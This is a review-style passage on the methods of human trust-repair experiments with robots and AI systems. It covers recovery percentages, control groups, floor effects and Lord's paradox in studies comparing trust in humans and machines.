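People regained only 0.9 points more trust on a 100-point scale in the delivery task than in the information task, although the apology looks more effective there. It is also unclear whether the task caused the difference. Naderi and colleagues write that they randomised the order of the tasks, but they present the information task as the second one and describe its final rating as trust "after two failures."

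The recovery percentages depend heavily on the starting point. Participants' average trust was 65.3 before they had worked with the robot. Trust after the failed delivery was only 8.3 points below that level, so the same rise of 8.6 points is a recovery of 104%. For the information task, recovery measured this way is 69%. Both starting points are valid, but a reader who sees only "44%" can't tell that trust had returned to its level before people met the robot.

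Recovery percentages also become unstable when little trust was lost, because the loss is the denominator. Suppose each of the three average ratings has an independent standard error of s points. If the loss is L points and the recovery is R, written as a fraction, the standard error of the recovery is approximately

(s / L) × √(1 + R² + (1 − R)²).

With s = 2 and a true recovery of 50%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points after a loss of 20 points. After a loss of 4 points, it is 61 percentage points, which makes the estimate almost useless. Ratings from the same people usually vary together, which reduces these errors, but the recovery percentage is still less certain when the loss is smaller.

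Recovery percentages are even worse for individuals. Someone who loses one point and then gains ten has a recovery of 1,000%, and the percentage is undefined for someone who loses nothing. A few people can therefore determine the average. It is safer to calculate the percentage from group averages, as in the robot study, and to report the loss and gain in points next to it.

A single percentage also can't show which beliefs recovered. Naderi and colleagues used a 14-item questionnaire on which participants rate how much of the time a robot will have qualities such as being reliable, friendly or responsible. In the delivery task, ratings of its warmth fell to the mid-60s after the failure and returned to the high 70s after the apology. Ratings of its competence fell from the 70s to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s. Agreement that the robot meets the needs of the task fell especially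 sharply after the failure, from 86 to 41. In the information task, warmth ratings also recovered only partly.

Similarly, in Kox and colleagues' experiment with explosives, an admission of error restored students' belief in their partner's goodwill more fully than their belief in its ability. This response is sensible, because an apology is no evidence that a robot can now find the right block.

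Some of the recovery in the warmth score may not reflect trust. The score includes items on whether the robot communicates effectively and gives appropriate feedback. Someone who has just heard the robot talk about its failure has reason to rate it higher on both, even if they would never rely on it again.

### The cost of asking again

Repeated questionnaires take time, and tired participants may stop reading the items. In the robot study, each person gave 98 item answers across seven moments, besides rating overall trust, and sessions lasted 90 to 120 minutes. Naderi and colleagues report no check for fatigue, so its effect on their results is unknown. The study by Scharowski and colleagues is mildly reassuring for shorter experiments. Participants answered about 40 questions after each of two videos, and the researchers removed only six people out of 1,500 because of how they had rated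 the quality of their own answers. But that study took 11 minutes on average, and tired people may not admit to careless answers.

Questions can also draw attention to the error. A participant who barely noticed a mistake may think more about it when asked whether the system is "deceptive" or will have a "harmful or injurious outcome." McGrath and colleagues warn that answering 12 items interrupts people's work with an AI and may influence that work, but they didn't test this.

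Participants may also guess the purpose of the experiment. Someone who rates their trust before a failure, after it, and again right after an apology can easily work out what the researchers hope to see, and may answer accordingly. A comparison group that answers the same questions without an apology controls for part of this, but not for the hint the apology gives.

Direct evidence on either problem seems to be missing from this literature, but it would be easy to collect. Researchers could leave out the post-violation questionnaire for a random half of the participants. If final trust differed between the halves, the questionnaire must have affected it.

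Shorter questionnaires reduce the burden. McGrath and colleagues cut the Jian questionnaire to three statements, that the user is confident in the system, that it is reliable, and that the user can trust it. They compared both versions in two experiments with 362 people in all, who read about an AI assistant that had helped them choose a phone plan well or badly. In the first experiment, its recommendations were either suitable or poor:

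| Version | Poor assistant | Good assistant | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 items | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 |
| 3 items | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 |

The short version separated the two assistants at least as well. In the second experiment, where the bad assistant favoured companies that had paid to rank higher on its list, the differences were 1.8 and 1.9 standard deviations. But each person answered only once, so neither experiment shows how the short version performs over several phases.

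The two versions are not interchangeable. The poor assistant scored 0.79 points lower on the short version, so switching to it after a failure would exaggerate the fall in trust by about that much. The short version also has no distrust items, so in the invented example it would measure Group B's lower trust but not the group's new suspicion.

A single rating is even quicker, and it is almost the only practical option when participants rate their trust after every trial. It may also be less noisy than often assumed. The three short items had an internal consistency of .97, which implies an average correlation of about .92 between them. One item would therefore distinguish a good assistant from a bad one nearly as well as all three, although smaller changes in trust would be harder to detect with one item.

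Walker and colleagues nevertheless advise using a single item only when there is no alternative. One rating can't separate warmth from competence, and researchers can't test it for invariance because a factor model needs several items. The person with the kidney stone gave a single rating each time, and a researcher couldn't have known from the 7 and the 5 alone that the chronic pain was the same.

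## Control groups and repeated errors: the robot co-worker experiments

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, used a three-item questionnaire to measure people's trust six times during a task with a robot. Unlike the drone and image classification experiments, theirs included a group that never saw an error. The other participants saw three errors, so the researchers could also test whether an apology still works when a robot repeats it.

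### Ten boxes and three errors

The 400 participants, recruited online, worked in a simulated warehouse. A robot picked ten boxes, one at a time. Participants checked the serial number on each box against the number on a monitor, then approved or rejected the box.

Each of the five groups had 80 people. In four of them, the robot picked the wrong box on its third, sixth and ninth turns. After each error, depending on the group, it apologised ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time"), promised to do better, denied the error or stayed silent. In the fifth group, it always picked the right box.

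The robot's errors were mild, since an attentive participant lost only a little time to them. Participants earned a point for catching a wrong box, just as they did for approving a right one, and lost a point only if they misjudged a box. The highest scorers received $5. The denial was plainly false, because participants could see both serial numbers.

Participants rated their trust before and after each error, and the group without errors gave ratings at the same boxes. Esterwood and Robert subtracted the earlier rating from the later one and called the result trust change. The later rating came after the robot had spoken, so trust change combines the trust lost through the error with any repair.

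In the drone experiment, participants rated their trust after the error and before the apology. Without a rating at that point, researchers cannot distinguish a group that happened to lose more trust after the error from a group whose trust repair failed.

### What each control group rules out

Trust can fall during an experiment because people get bored or because they learn through practice how simple the robot is. It can also rise after an error without any repair, as it did among people who heard no apology from the drone. Experiments need a separate control group for each of these possibilities.

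Suppose that trust changes by −0.2 points on average in the group without errors, by −1.0 when the robot errs and stays silent, and by −0.6 when it errs and apologises. These invented figures allow three comparisons:

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence against no error | −1.0 − (−0.2) = −0.8 | Effect of the error | Boredom, practice, repeated questions |
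| Apology against silence | −0.6 − (−1.0) = +0.4 | Effect of the apology | Passive recovery |
| Apology against no error | −0.6 − (−0.2) = −0.4 | Damage that remains | Boredom, practice, repeated questions |

The apology repaired half of the damage to trust (0.4 of 0.8 points). Without the no-error group, researchers would put the damage at 1.0 points and the repaired share at 40%. They needed the silent group to tell whether the apology had any effect.

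Esterwood and Robert checked their manipulation by comparing the silence condition with the no-error condition. Trust change was significantly worse with an error at all three points (p < .005). This is a stronger check than the fall in trust that Kox and colleagues reported, because boredom would have affected both groups. The difference also includes any trust the robot would have gained by picking the right box, so it doesn't measure only lost trust.

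The silent group is also an imperfect control, because people may prefer a robot that responds, whatever it says. Comparing the apology with the promise avoids this problem, because the robot spoke in both groups.

Removing participants may also have undermined the random assignment. Esterwood and Robert removed and replaced 296 people who failed attention checks, so the results leave out more than 40% of those who started. If one version of the robot bored people more than another, the people who remained in each group would no longer be comparable. A count of removals by group would show whether this is a concern.

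### Did the apologies work, and did they wear out?

Esterwood and Robert mainly wanted to know whether people's beliefs about a robot's mind affect how well trust repairs work. Before the task, participants rated how capable the robot was of conscious experience, such as emotion or pain. For each additional point on that scale, trust change was 0.44 points better in the apology group and 0.32 points better in the denial group. In the promise group, it did not vary with the rating (−0.01). They conclude that apologies and denials work better on people who attribute conscious experience to the robot.

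Comparison with the silent group supports that conclusion for the apology but not for the denial. The silent group received no repair, yet its trust change also improved by 0.15 points per scale point. Subtracting this leaves 0.29 for the apology (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.54) and 0.17 for the denial (−0.06 to 0.41). Esterwood and Robert tested whether each slope differed from zero and compared the three repairs with each other. They also needed to compare the denial's slope with the silent group's, and their own model shows no significant difference between the two (p = .147).

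A designer can't use the same model to tell whether an apology helps on average, because its coefficient for the apology, 0.05, applies to somebody who scored zero on both conscious experience and intentional agency (the ability to plan and act on goals). A model without the interactions between the apology and those two scores would give the average effect.

The repairs did not clearly become less effective with repeated errors. Allowing the effect of each repair to differ between the three errors did not significantly improve the model (p = .29). Trust fell by 0.14 points less at the second error than at the first, while the fall at the third did not differ significantly from the fall at the first. People may have become more forgiving by the second error, or they may have had less trust left to lose.

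In an earlier experiment in the series, repairs significantly affected trust only after the second of three errors, according to Esterwood's (2023) *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*. This suggested that timing mattered, but the larger experiment tested directly whether the effect differed between errors and found no clear sign that it did.

### What "three strikes" can mean

The other paper, *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), tested explanations as well as apologies, denials and promises, and measured how trustworthy people found the robot rather than how much they trusted it. After three errors, none of the four strategies had fully restored ratings of the robot's overall trustworthiness, ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did restore ratings of its benevolence. Denials were the least effective strategy throughout.

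Participants rated trustworthiness only once, which Esterwood acknowledges as a limitation. The whole finding therefore depends on comparison with the group whose robot made no errors. "Fully restored" can only mean that participants rated their robot as highly as the no-error group did, not that they returned to their own earlier rating.

That standard is too high for ratings of ability. A robot that picks three wrong boxes out of ten is less able than one that makes no mistakes, so people seem right to rate it lower.

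The result for benevolence needs the opposite caution, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a remaining difference. The University of Michigan's press release *Robot* gives the sample as 240 people. If the researchers divided them equally among four strategies and two control groups, each group had 40, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.63 standard deviations or more. A claim of full restoration would need an equivalence test to show that the remaining difference is smaller than an amount chosen in advance.

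In the press release, Robert says the results support the adage "three strikes and you're out." Without ratings after one and two errors, however, the results don't show that the third error is the limit. One error might have been enough to prevent full restoration.

The two 2023 papers probably describe different participants. Their sample sizes and strategies differ, and in July 2023 Esterwood listed *Three Strikes* among his finished studies but described his research on mind perception as forthcoming. Only the participants' records could rule out overlap. Both papers use the same simulated warehouse and task, so even if the samples are separate, agreement between the papers doesn't show that the results hold for other robots.

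Both improve on a preliminary 2021 report, *Do You Still Trust Me?*, in which Esterwood and Robert gave the first 164 participants one of the same four repairs after each error, with no control group of either kind. They could therefore rank the strategies but not say whether any was better than silence. The ranking also depends on how the repairs were worded. The robot's explanation, "I see, that was the wrong serial number," told people what went wrong but not why.

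Later work supports modest expectations of trust repair by robots. Esterwood and Robert combined 22 experiments with 3,763 participants, including only experiments that had a no-repair group. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that repair had a significant but small overall effect, with apologies and explanations working best. Esterwood called the effect too small to be practically meaningful. Whether that is true depends on the setting, since an apology takes a designer almost no effort to add, but the judgement is a useful correction to experiments that attribute all of the recovery to repair.

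### When participants miss the error

Participants could easily notice the warehouse errors because their job was to check for them. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2025), most participants missed the planned errors, and trust changed in the opposite direction to the one expected.

The 42 participants watched an industrial robot arm move towards one of six coloured squares. They had to tap the same square on a tablet as early as they could, and a quick answer left more time for a memory task. The robot's screen showed eyes looking at the target, arrows pointing at it or no cue, with 14 people in each group. The second of three blocks contained two trials in which the eyes or arrows indicated the wrong square. Participants rated their trust at the start and after each block.

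Trust fell after the first block (p = .018), although the cues had worked perfectly. It rose after the block with the errors (p = .008) and again after the last block (p = .003).

Nothing could mislead the group without cues, so it served as a no-error control. The change in its trust did not differ significantly from that in the other groups, so the errors can't explain the rise. With 14 people per group, the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about one standard deviation, but no group showed any sign of the expected fall. If the researchers had put the errors in the first block and left out this control group, they would have found a convincing drop in trust and attributed it to the cues.

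In Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch's experiment, only 9 of the 28 participants with cues reported noticing the misleading ones, and 20 said they had used the cues only sometimes or never. If an error lowers trust by one point among those who notice it and not at all among the rest, the average falls by 9/28 ≈ 0.32 points. Detecting that fall requires (28/9)² ≈ 10 times as many people as detecting a one-point average fall with the same reliability.

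Comparing only the nine who noticed with everyone in the no-cue group would undo the random assignment, because participants were not randomly assigned to notice. Those nine may have watched the cues more closely or doubted the robot from the start.

The fall in the first block may have come from an error the researchers hadn't planned. Eleven participants thought the arm itself was faulty because it did not move straight to its target. People may have found this movement odd at first and then got used to it, which would fit the later rise. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch also suggest that growing familiarity with the robot's motion affected the ratings.

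In their next paper, *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust in interaction*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) changed the procedure and ran it twice, with 42 new people each time. They told participants what the cues meant and showed them a demonstration. They also exaggerated the difference between near and far targets and had the cues point steadily at the target instead of first following the arm. The misleading cues came in trials 7 and 8 of the 14 in the middle block.

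This time, trust mostly rose, fell and recovered in the groups that saw errors. People also took longer to look at the target and to respond after the misleading cues, which is behavioural evidence that they had noticed the errors.

The most likely reason for the difference is that participants now relied on the cues and so noticed when they failed. The demonstration may also have got people used to the arm's path before the first block, which would explain why trust no longer fell during that block. Since the researchers made all the changes together, the results can't show which mattered. Even the improved experiment probably understates the immediate loss of trust, because six correct trials followed the last misleading cue before the block ended.

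The two papers also show why trust ratings alone make a poor manipulation check. If trust doesn't fall after an error, people may have forgiven the error or may never have noticed it. Esterwood and Robert could use their check to establish that their errors worked, but if it had failed, they couldn't have used it to find out why. Asking people at the end what they noticed distinguishes the two cases.

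### The same failure again, or a different one

The warehouse robot made the same kind of mistake every time. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, tested whether varied failures damage trust more. Each of 54 people solved six tangram puzzles with a real one-armed robot, which failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles.

The robot froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding it. Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw each of the three failures once. For every participant, the robot showed a different level of awareness at each failure: it ignored its mistake, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the mistake and, where necessary, fixed it.

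Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 6.66 after the first puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure. After that, whether the failures were the same or mixed had no significant effect on trust (p = .36). Tabatabaei and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that repeating the same failure reduced both trust and perceived intelligence less than mixed failures did. Perceived intelligence differed significantly between the two conditions after the second failure but not after the third, and the overall test of whether this difference changed over time was not significant (p = .10).

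The experiment wasn't well suited to answering the question. With 18 people in one group and 36 in the other, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. It also had no group without failures, and participants gave no ratings after the two error-free puzzles in between, so any recovery there went unrecorded. The first ratings were so close to the top of the scale that they had little room to rise.

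Awareness had a much clearer effect (p < .001), partly because each person experienced all three levels. People trusted the robot more when it acknowledged a failed grip or a misplaced piece. Acknowledging the freeze made no significant difference, perhaps because the robot had already resumed work.

The benefit attributed to the robot's awareness may have come from its apology, or from its speaking at all. Every acknowledgement included an apology, while the unaware robot said nothing about its failure. Participants did not trust the robot that also named and corrected its mistake significantly more than the one that only acknowledged a possible problem (p = .15 for the failed grip and p = .49 for the misplaced piece). Testing a robot that says "I didn't close my gripper" without apologising would help to separate these effects.

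The robot's response to one failure also affected ratings after the next (p < .05). Tabatabaei and colleagues counterbalanced the order and included the earlier response in their model, as this kind of within-subject treatment requires. They also cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had offered nothing. The warehouse robot broke its promise twice in the same way.

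### Failures close together and far apart

Errors can also be bunched or scattered. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) varied the spacing of failures while keeping their number the same, but the trusting parties were language models, not people.

Four agents played a series of games in which the team needed a four-part password to escape. Each agent had only its own part. It could pay one coin to work out another part for itself, or save the coin and trust its teammate. An agent that entered a wrong password died in the game, and if no agent entered a password, the game eliminated one at random. The same language model controlled three of the agents, while the fourth followed a script that set when it would be wrong.

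Chen measured trust by how much less an agent checked its teammates than a copy of the same model did with no memory of earlier games. With a teammate that was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.9 checks per game without memory and 1.3 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little difference, with 6.2 checks without memory and 5.7 with it.

In the comparison of spacing, the scripted teammate failed in games 1 and 2 or in games 1 and 5, out of 11. These are the results for the two Claude models, averaged over the games in which the teammate was right:

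| Model | Failures in games | Checks per game | Share of checks aimed at the failed teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 and 2 | 2.13 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 and 5 | 2.11 | 24% |

Chen concludes that clustered failures delay recovery more than scattered ones. In these figures, the delay appears only in whom the agents checked. How much they checked, Chen's main measure of trust, was practically the same for clustered and scattered failures.

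The averages are also biased towards the scattered schedule, because three of its nine error-free games came before the second failure, whereas all nine in the clustered schedule came after both. If agents in those three games behaved like agents that had seen only one failure, and every game counts equally, Opus aimed about 43% of its checks at the teammate after the second scattered failure, not 37%, which would remove over a third of the gap. Sonnet's figure would stay at about 23%, so its gap would not change.

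The position of the failures may matter as well as their spacing. When the two adjacent failures came in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed 27% of its checks at the teammate, or about 35% after a similar correction for the games before any failure. Both figures are lower than those for scattered failures. Each schedule had only ten runs per model, so the direction of any effect for Opus is uncertain.

Chen suggests that the agents carry trust forward as a compressed story, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable" and two isolated ones do not. That is plausible for these language models because they took a written summary from one game to the next. The experiment provides no evidence that people compress their experience in a similar way, though they might. Human memories also fade, and a person who has been let down may be annoyed as well as better informed. The models also differed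 from one another. After a single early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the culprit, while the two Claude models did not single it out.

Some of the method also works with people. Researchers can charge participants for checking a system's work and see how much they are willing to pay. They can't erase a participant's memory to get Chen's baseline, but a separate group new to the system would give an approximate one.

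The warehouse task also makes it easy to test the effect of the spacing between errors in people. The robot could pick the wrong box on turns 5 and 6 for half the participants and on turns 2 and 6 for the rest. Both groups would see two errors and give the final rating equally long after the last one.

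## Comparing a machine with a human after the same failure

The warehouse experiments can't show whether people would have reacted differently if a human colleague had picked the wrong boxes. Langer, König and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, made this comparison in personnel selection. Half of their participants received shortlists of job applicants from a colleague, and half from an automated system. Both helpers produced several shortlists that favoured men. Trust in the system started lower, fell less and recovered less than trust in the colleague. A lower starting point can produce a smaller fall by itself, so the smaller fall may not mean that people were more lenient towards the machine.

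### Twelve rounds of shortlists

Participants imagined hiring trainees for a large insurance company. In each of 12 rounds, they saw six to eight preselected applicants, each with a photo and a few facts such as age, school grade and work experience. They knew the company wanted diversity, customer satisfaction and innovation, and they could look up how many men and women had applied. They then accepted or rejected the shortlist.

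In rounds 5 to 8, the shortlists consisted mostly of men. Before round 9, participants read an acknowledgement of the imbalance, an apology and a statement that the issue "has been solved." As a second between-subject factor, half of each group learned at the start that their helper usually did good work but could make errors.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 in every round. In six rounds they also rated the helper's ability, integrity (whether it decided without bias) and benevolence.

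Langer and colleagues recruited 211 people but analysed only 121, nearly all of them psychology students. They removed 74 people for misremembering whether their helper was human or whether they had read the warning about errors. The four groups analysed had between 25 and 35 people each.

### A smaller fall and a smaller recovery

Trust fell more for the human than for the system, the opposite of what Langer and colleagues had predicted. They based their prediction on the perfect automation schema, the idea that people expect machines to be flawless and therefore punish their errors more than human ones. The sizes in this table are in standard deviations and are derived from the published test results.

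| Rating | Higher in round 1 | Fell less after the biased shortlists |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Human, by about 0.8 | System |
| Ability | Human, by about 1.0 | System |
| Integrity | System, by about 0.7 | System |
| Benevolence | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Trust, ability and integrity ratings also rose less for the system than for the human colleague after the apology. Langer and colleagues point out that participants may have interpreted the same words differently, assuming that the colleague had received training but that developers had repaired the system. Everyone read the apology and then saw a better shortlist, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

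People's decisions hardly differed between the groups:

| Share of shortlists accepted | Rounds 1–4 | Rounds 5–8 | Rounds 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| System | 69% | 28% | 69% |

This is consistent with the ratings, because participants could see for themselves that a shortlist was mostly male and so had little need to rely on their opinion of the human or machine that had produced it.

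When the system failed, trust in it fell more among people who had read the warning about errors, although the warning was supposed to reduce that loss. Their trust also recovered more. After the apology, they accepted 74% of the system's shortlists, compared with 62% among people who hadn't read the warning (p < .05). That p-value is too low, because the test treats about 240 decisions by 60 people as independent. When Langer and colleagues included the people who had failed the memory checks, for a total of 198, most of the warning's effects on the ratings were no longer significant, but the differences between human and system remained.

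### Less room to fall

Langer and colleagues acknowledge that trust in the system "could not suffer as much" because it started lower. In an invented example, four people rate their trust in a human at 4, 5, 6 and 7, and four others rate their trust in a machine at 2, 3, 4 and 5. A failure lowers each person's trust by 3 points, but the lowest answer on the scale is 1, so the two people who rated the machine at 2 and 3 can't report their full loss.

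| Average rating | Before | After the failure | After the apology | Fall | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Machine | 3.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

All eight people reacted identically, yet trust in the machine appears to fall less after the failure and rise less after the apology. This floor effect produces the same pattern that Langer and colleagues found.

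A floor effect can occur even when average trust is well above the minimum, because it takes only some participants near the bottom of the scale. Trust in Langer's system averaged about 3.3 over all 12 rounds, so some participants probably had little room to lower their ratings during the biased rounds. Counting how many chose the lowest answer in each round would show how serious the problem was.

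Different starting levels of trust make losses hard to compare, even if no rating reaches the bottom of the scale. Suppose a failure removes a third of the trust above the scale's minimum of 1. Trust in a human that starts at 5.5 falls by 1.5 points, and trust in a machine that starts at 4 falls by 1 point. The human has lost more trust in points but the same amount as a proportion, and nothing in a questionnaire establishes which comparison is right.

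The integrity ratings are harder to explain away. The system's ratings started higher than the human's and so had further to fall, but they fell less. A ceiling effect is unlikely, since integrity ratings averaged only 4.2 out of 7 over the experiment. This reasoning depends on the system still being ahead in round 3, when integrity was last rated before the biased shortlists, and the gap had changed somewhat by then (p = .02).

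Participants therefore probably did hold the bias against the human more than against the machine. Langer and colleagues suggest that people are quicker to see an intention to discriminate in a human than in a machine. If so, the result may not apply to an innocent mistake such as picking the wrong box.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Trust in hybrid human-automated decision-support* (Kares, König and colleagues, 2023), found no such difference. The researchers showed 170 people a single shortlist of job applicants and 154 others a single list of employees for a bonus. Each list was either gender-balanced or mostly male, and it came from a human, a system or both together. Participants rated their trust once, from 1 to 5. They trusted lists from a system alone less than lists from a human, and they trusted lists from both together about as much as lists from a human alone.

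In the first study, the mostly male list lowered trust in the human by 0.46 points and trust in the system by 0.26. The 0.20-point difference is in the same direction as Langer's result, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.44 to 0.85, so it neither confirms nor contradicts that result. Trust in the system was only 2.20 even with a balanced list, which again left little room for it to fall. Kares and colleagues suggest that one biased list may be too weak a violation and that people need to see several.

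### Why adjusting for the first rating can mislead

It may seem natural to deal with unequal starting points by adjusting for the first rating, as Pareek and colleagues did with their image classifier. Comparing changes in trust and adjusting for the first rating both use the same formula:

estimated difference = gap in later ratings − b × gap in first ratings.

For change scores, b is 1, while for adjustment it is the slope that links people's later ratings to their first ones and is usually below 1. *Does Exercise Improve Cognitive Performance?* describes a consensus that adjustment is the better method when random assignment has made the groups equivalent at the start.

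Pareek's experiment met that condition because the earlier ratings came before any message. Langer and colleagues also assigned people at random, but participants already knew whether their helper was human when they first rated it. The gap in first ratings was therefore an effect of the treatment, and adjustment works poorly for such a gap.

Suppose nothing goes wrong at all. Trust averages 5.5 for a human and 4.0 for a machine, both times that people rate it, and the slope is 0.6. Adjustment compares people who gave the same first rating, for example 4.75. That is low for the human group and high for the machine group, and in both cases some of the departure from the average is noise. The expected second ratings are

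human: 5.5 + 0.6 × (4.75 − 5.5) = 5.05

machine: 4.0 + 0.6 × (4.75 − 4.0) = 4.45.

The analysis shows trust in the human holding up better by 0.6 points, although neither average changed. Comparing change scores correctly gives a difference of zero. *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* shows the same problem in simulated data on children whose abilities stayed constant between two tests.

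The disagreement between the two methods is called Lord's paradox, after the statistician Frederic Lord. In his 1967 example, a university weighs its students in September and again in June. *Lord's Paradox and two network meta-analysis models* illustrates this with invented figures, in which the women's average weight falls from 56.20 kg to 55.75 kg and the men's from 70.90 kg to 70.08 kg. One statistician compares the changes and finds no difference between the sexes. Another compares men and women who weighed the same in September, finds the men are heavier in June, and concludes that the sexes responded differently to the university's food.

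*Target parameters and bias in non-causal change-score analyses with measurement errors* describes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that the right method depends on the question. The total effect of having a machine as helper includes any effect of trust in it starting lower. Langer and colleagues assigned people at random, so they can estimate this total effect by comparing average changes. The direct effect excludes any effect that occurs through the starting level of trust, and estimating it requires adjusting for that level.

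The claim that people are more lenient towards machines is about the direct effect. Adjusting for the first rating isolates that effect only under two assumptions that random assignment doesn't guarantee: the first rating measures trust without much error, and no other trait, such as a general tendency to trust, influences both the first rating and the later ones.

Comparing changes is less reliable when people already belong to their groups, as soldiers and civilians do. *Analyses of ‘change scores’ do not estimate causal effects in observational data* argues that neither method gives the total effect when the groups' first scores differ.

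### A human and a robot giving building instructions

A master's thesis from Delft shows with real ratings how much the choice of method matters. Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, had 40 people build figures from blocks by following spoken instructions. Half worked with a human-like robot called Navel, and half with a person who was secretly part of the experiment. The human teammate paused before answering questions to match the robot's delay.

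The first round went well. In the second, the teammate left out a block and then took the blame. Before the third, it apologised, explained the error and promised to be more careful. It then gave correct instructions.

| Average trust | After round 1 | After the mistake | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
| Robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |

Trust in the human fell by 1.31 points and trust in the robot by 0.33. Guo suggests that people lost more trust in the human because they had expected more. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if trust in the human had more room to fall.

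It is unclear which teammate fared better in the experiment. Trust in the robot ended 0.49 points above its starting level and trust in the human ended 0.19 points below, so the robot is ahead by 0.68 points on change scores. On final ratings, the human is ahead by 0.51. Adjusting for the difference in starting trust, with an assumed slope of 0.5, puts the robot ahead by about 0.1 points (5.24 − 5.75 + 0.5 × 1.19), which is practically a tie.

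The separate parts of the questionnaire are more informative. Overall trust is the average of three scores:

| Score | Human, before and after the mistake | Robot, before and after the mistake | How much more the human lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 6.32, 4.31 | 6.19, 4.39 | 0.21 |
| Benevolence | 5.39, 5.22 | 3.36, 4.54 | 1.35 |
| Willingness to rely | 6.10, 4.35 | 4.71, 4.34 | 1.38 |

Competence offers the fairest comparison because both teammates started with almost the same rating. Their ratings then fell by similar amounts, but the uncertainty is about 0.7 points either way, so a moderate difference remains possible. Benevolence accounts for nearly half of the difference in overall trust, but only because people rated the robot as kinder after its mistake than before. By then they had worked with it for longer and had just heard it accept the blame, so the higher rating isn't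 evidence that they forgave its error more easily than the human's.

People ended up almost equally willing to rely on the machine and the human. A single mistake may have brought them to a similar judgement wherever they had started, in which case how far their willingness fell mostly reflects their first impression.

The groups were also small, and Guo tried to balance age and gender and took account of people's availability and travel time, rather than assigning people purely at random. Some of the gap in first ratings may therefore come from who was in each group, although people's caution about robots probably explains more of it.

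### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

The perfect automation schema predicts that trust in a machine starts higher than trust in a human and falls further after an error. In line with the prediction of higher initial trust, *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* still states that people who haven't seen a machine at work often assume it is perfect, but Langer's and Guo's participants did not start out that way.

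*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) tested both predictions in three online experiments with about 270 to 280 people each. Participants made ten decisions with advice from an AI, a conventional decision support system or an experienced colleague. They all learned that their adviser was more than 90% reliable. For half of them, the adviser made an obvious mistake on the seventh decision, such as recommending a full loan for an unemployed person with large debts. For the other half, the adviser was always right. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 at the end.

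| Task | Human | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| Simulated X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical containers | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

People trusted the human most in every task, contrary to the first prediction. A mistake did not lower trust in either machine significantly more than it lowered trust in the human, so the results did not support the second prediction either.

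The design improves on Langer's by giving each type of adviser its own error-free control group, but it was poorly suited to detecting a difference in forgiveness. In the X-ray task, a mistake lowered trust by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but the experiment could reliably detect a difference only if the AI lost about 0.8 standard deviations more trust than the human. Participants also received three correct pieces of advice between the mistake and the trust rating, which gave them time to forgive.

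Rieger and colleagues couldn't distinguish inattention from overtrust, so they also removed 77 people who had followed the wrong advice exactly. Only people given wrong advice could be removed this way, so the removal may have taken the most trusting participants out of those groups alone. If people followed an AI's bad advice more often than a colleague's, the removal would also have distorted the comparison between advisers.

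In a later X-ray experiment, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023, *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*) tracked trust as participants' support went from perfect to imperfect and back to perfect. They told participants that the support came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Trust was highest for the expert, lower for the AI and lowest for the novice. It fell and then recovered in all three groups, and forgiveness did not differ between them.

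Including a novice makes the experiment a much better test of whether people are more lenient towards machines. With only an expert and an AI, trust in the AI could fall less because it started lower. Trust in the novice started lower still, so it should fall least if the starting point explains the difference, whereas trust in the AI should fall least if people are more lenient towards machines. The experiment found neither pattern.

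The ranking may also help explain why older studies supported the schema. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey note that their human adviser was an expert, unlike the human partners in earlier work. Before a failure, participants can trust an AI more than a human novice but less than a human expert, so a researcher can reverse the initial result by changing how the instructions describe the human.

In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues name the new pattern, in which trust in AI stays below trust in human experts throughout but falls and recovers in the same way. Trust in machines does not always start lower, however. In *Putting a human in the loop*, 66% of participants who had to delegate a decision chose an algorithm over another person, although they knew that the two were equally accurate. Participants in the loan experiment trusted a human colleague's advice most, but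 when asked who should judge their own application, they preferred either machine to a human.

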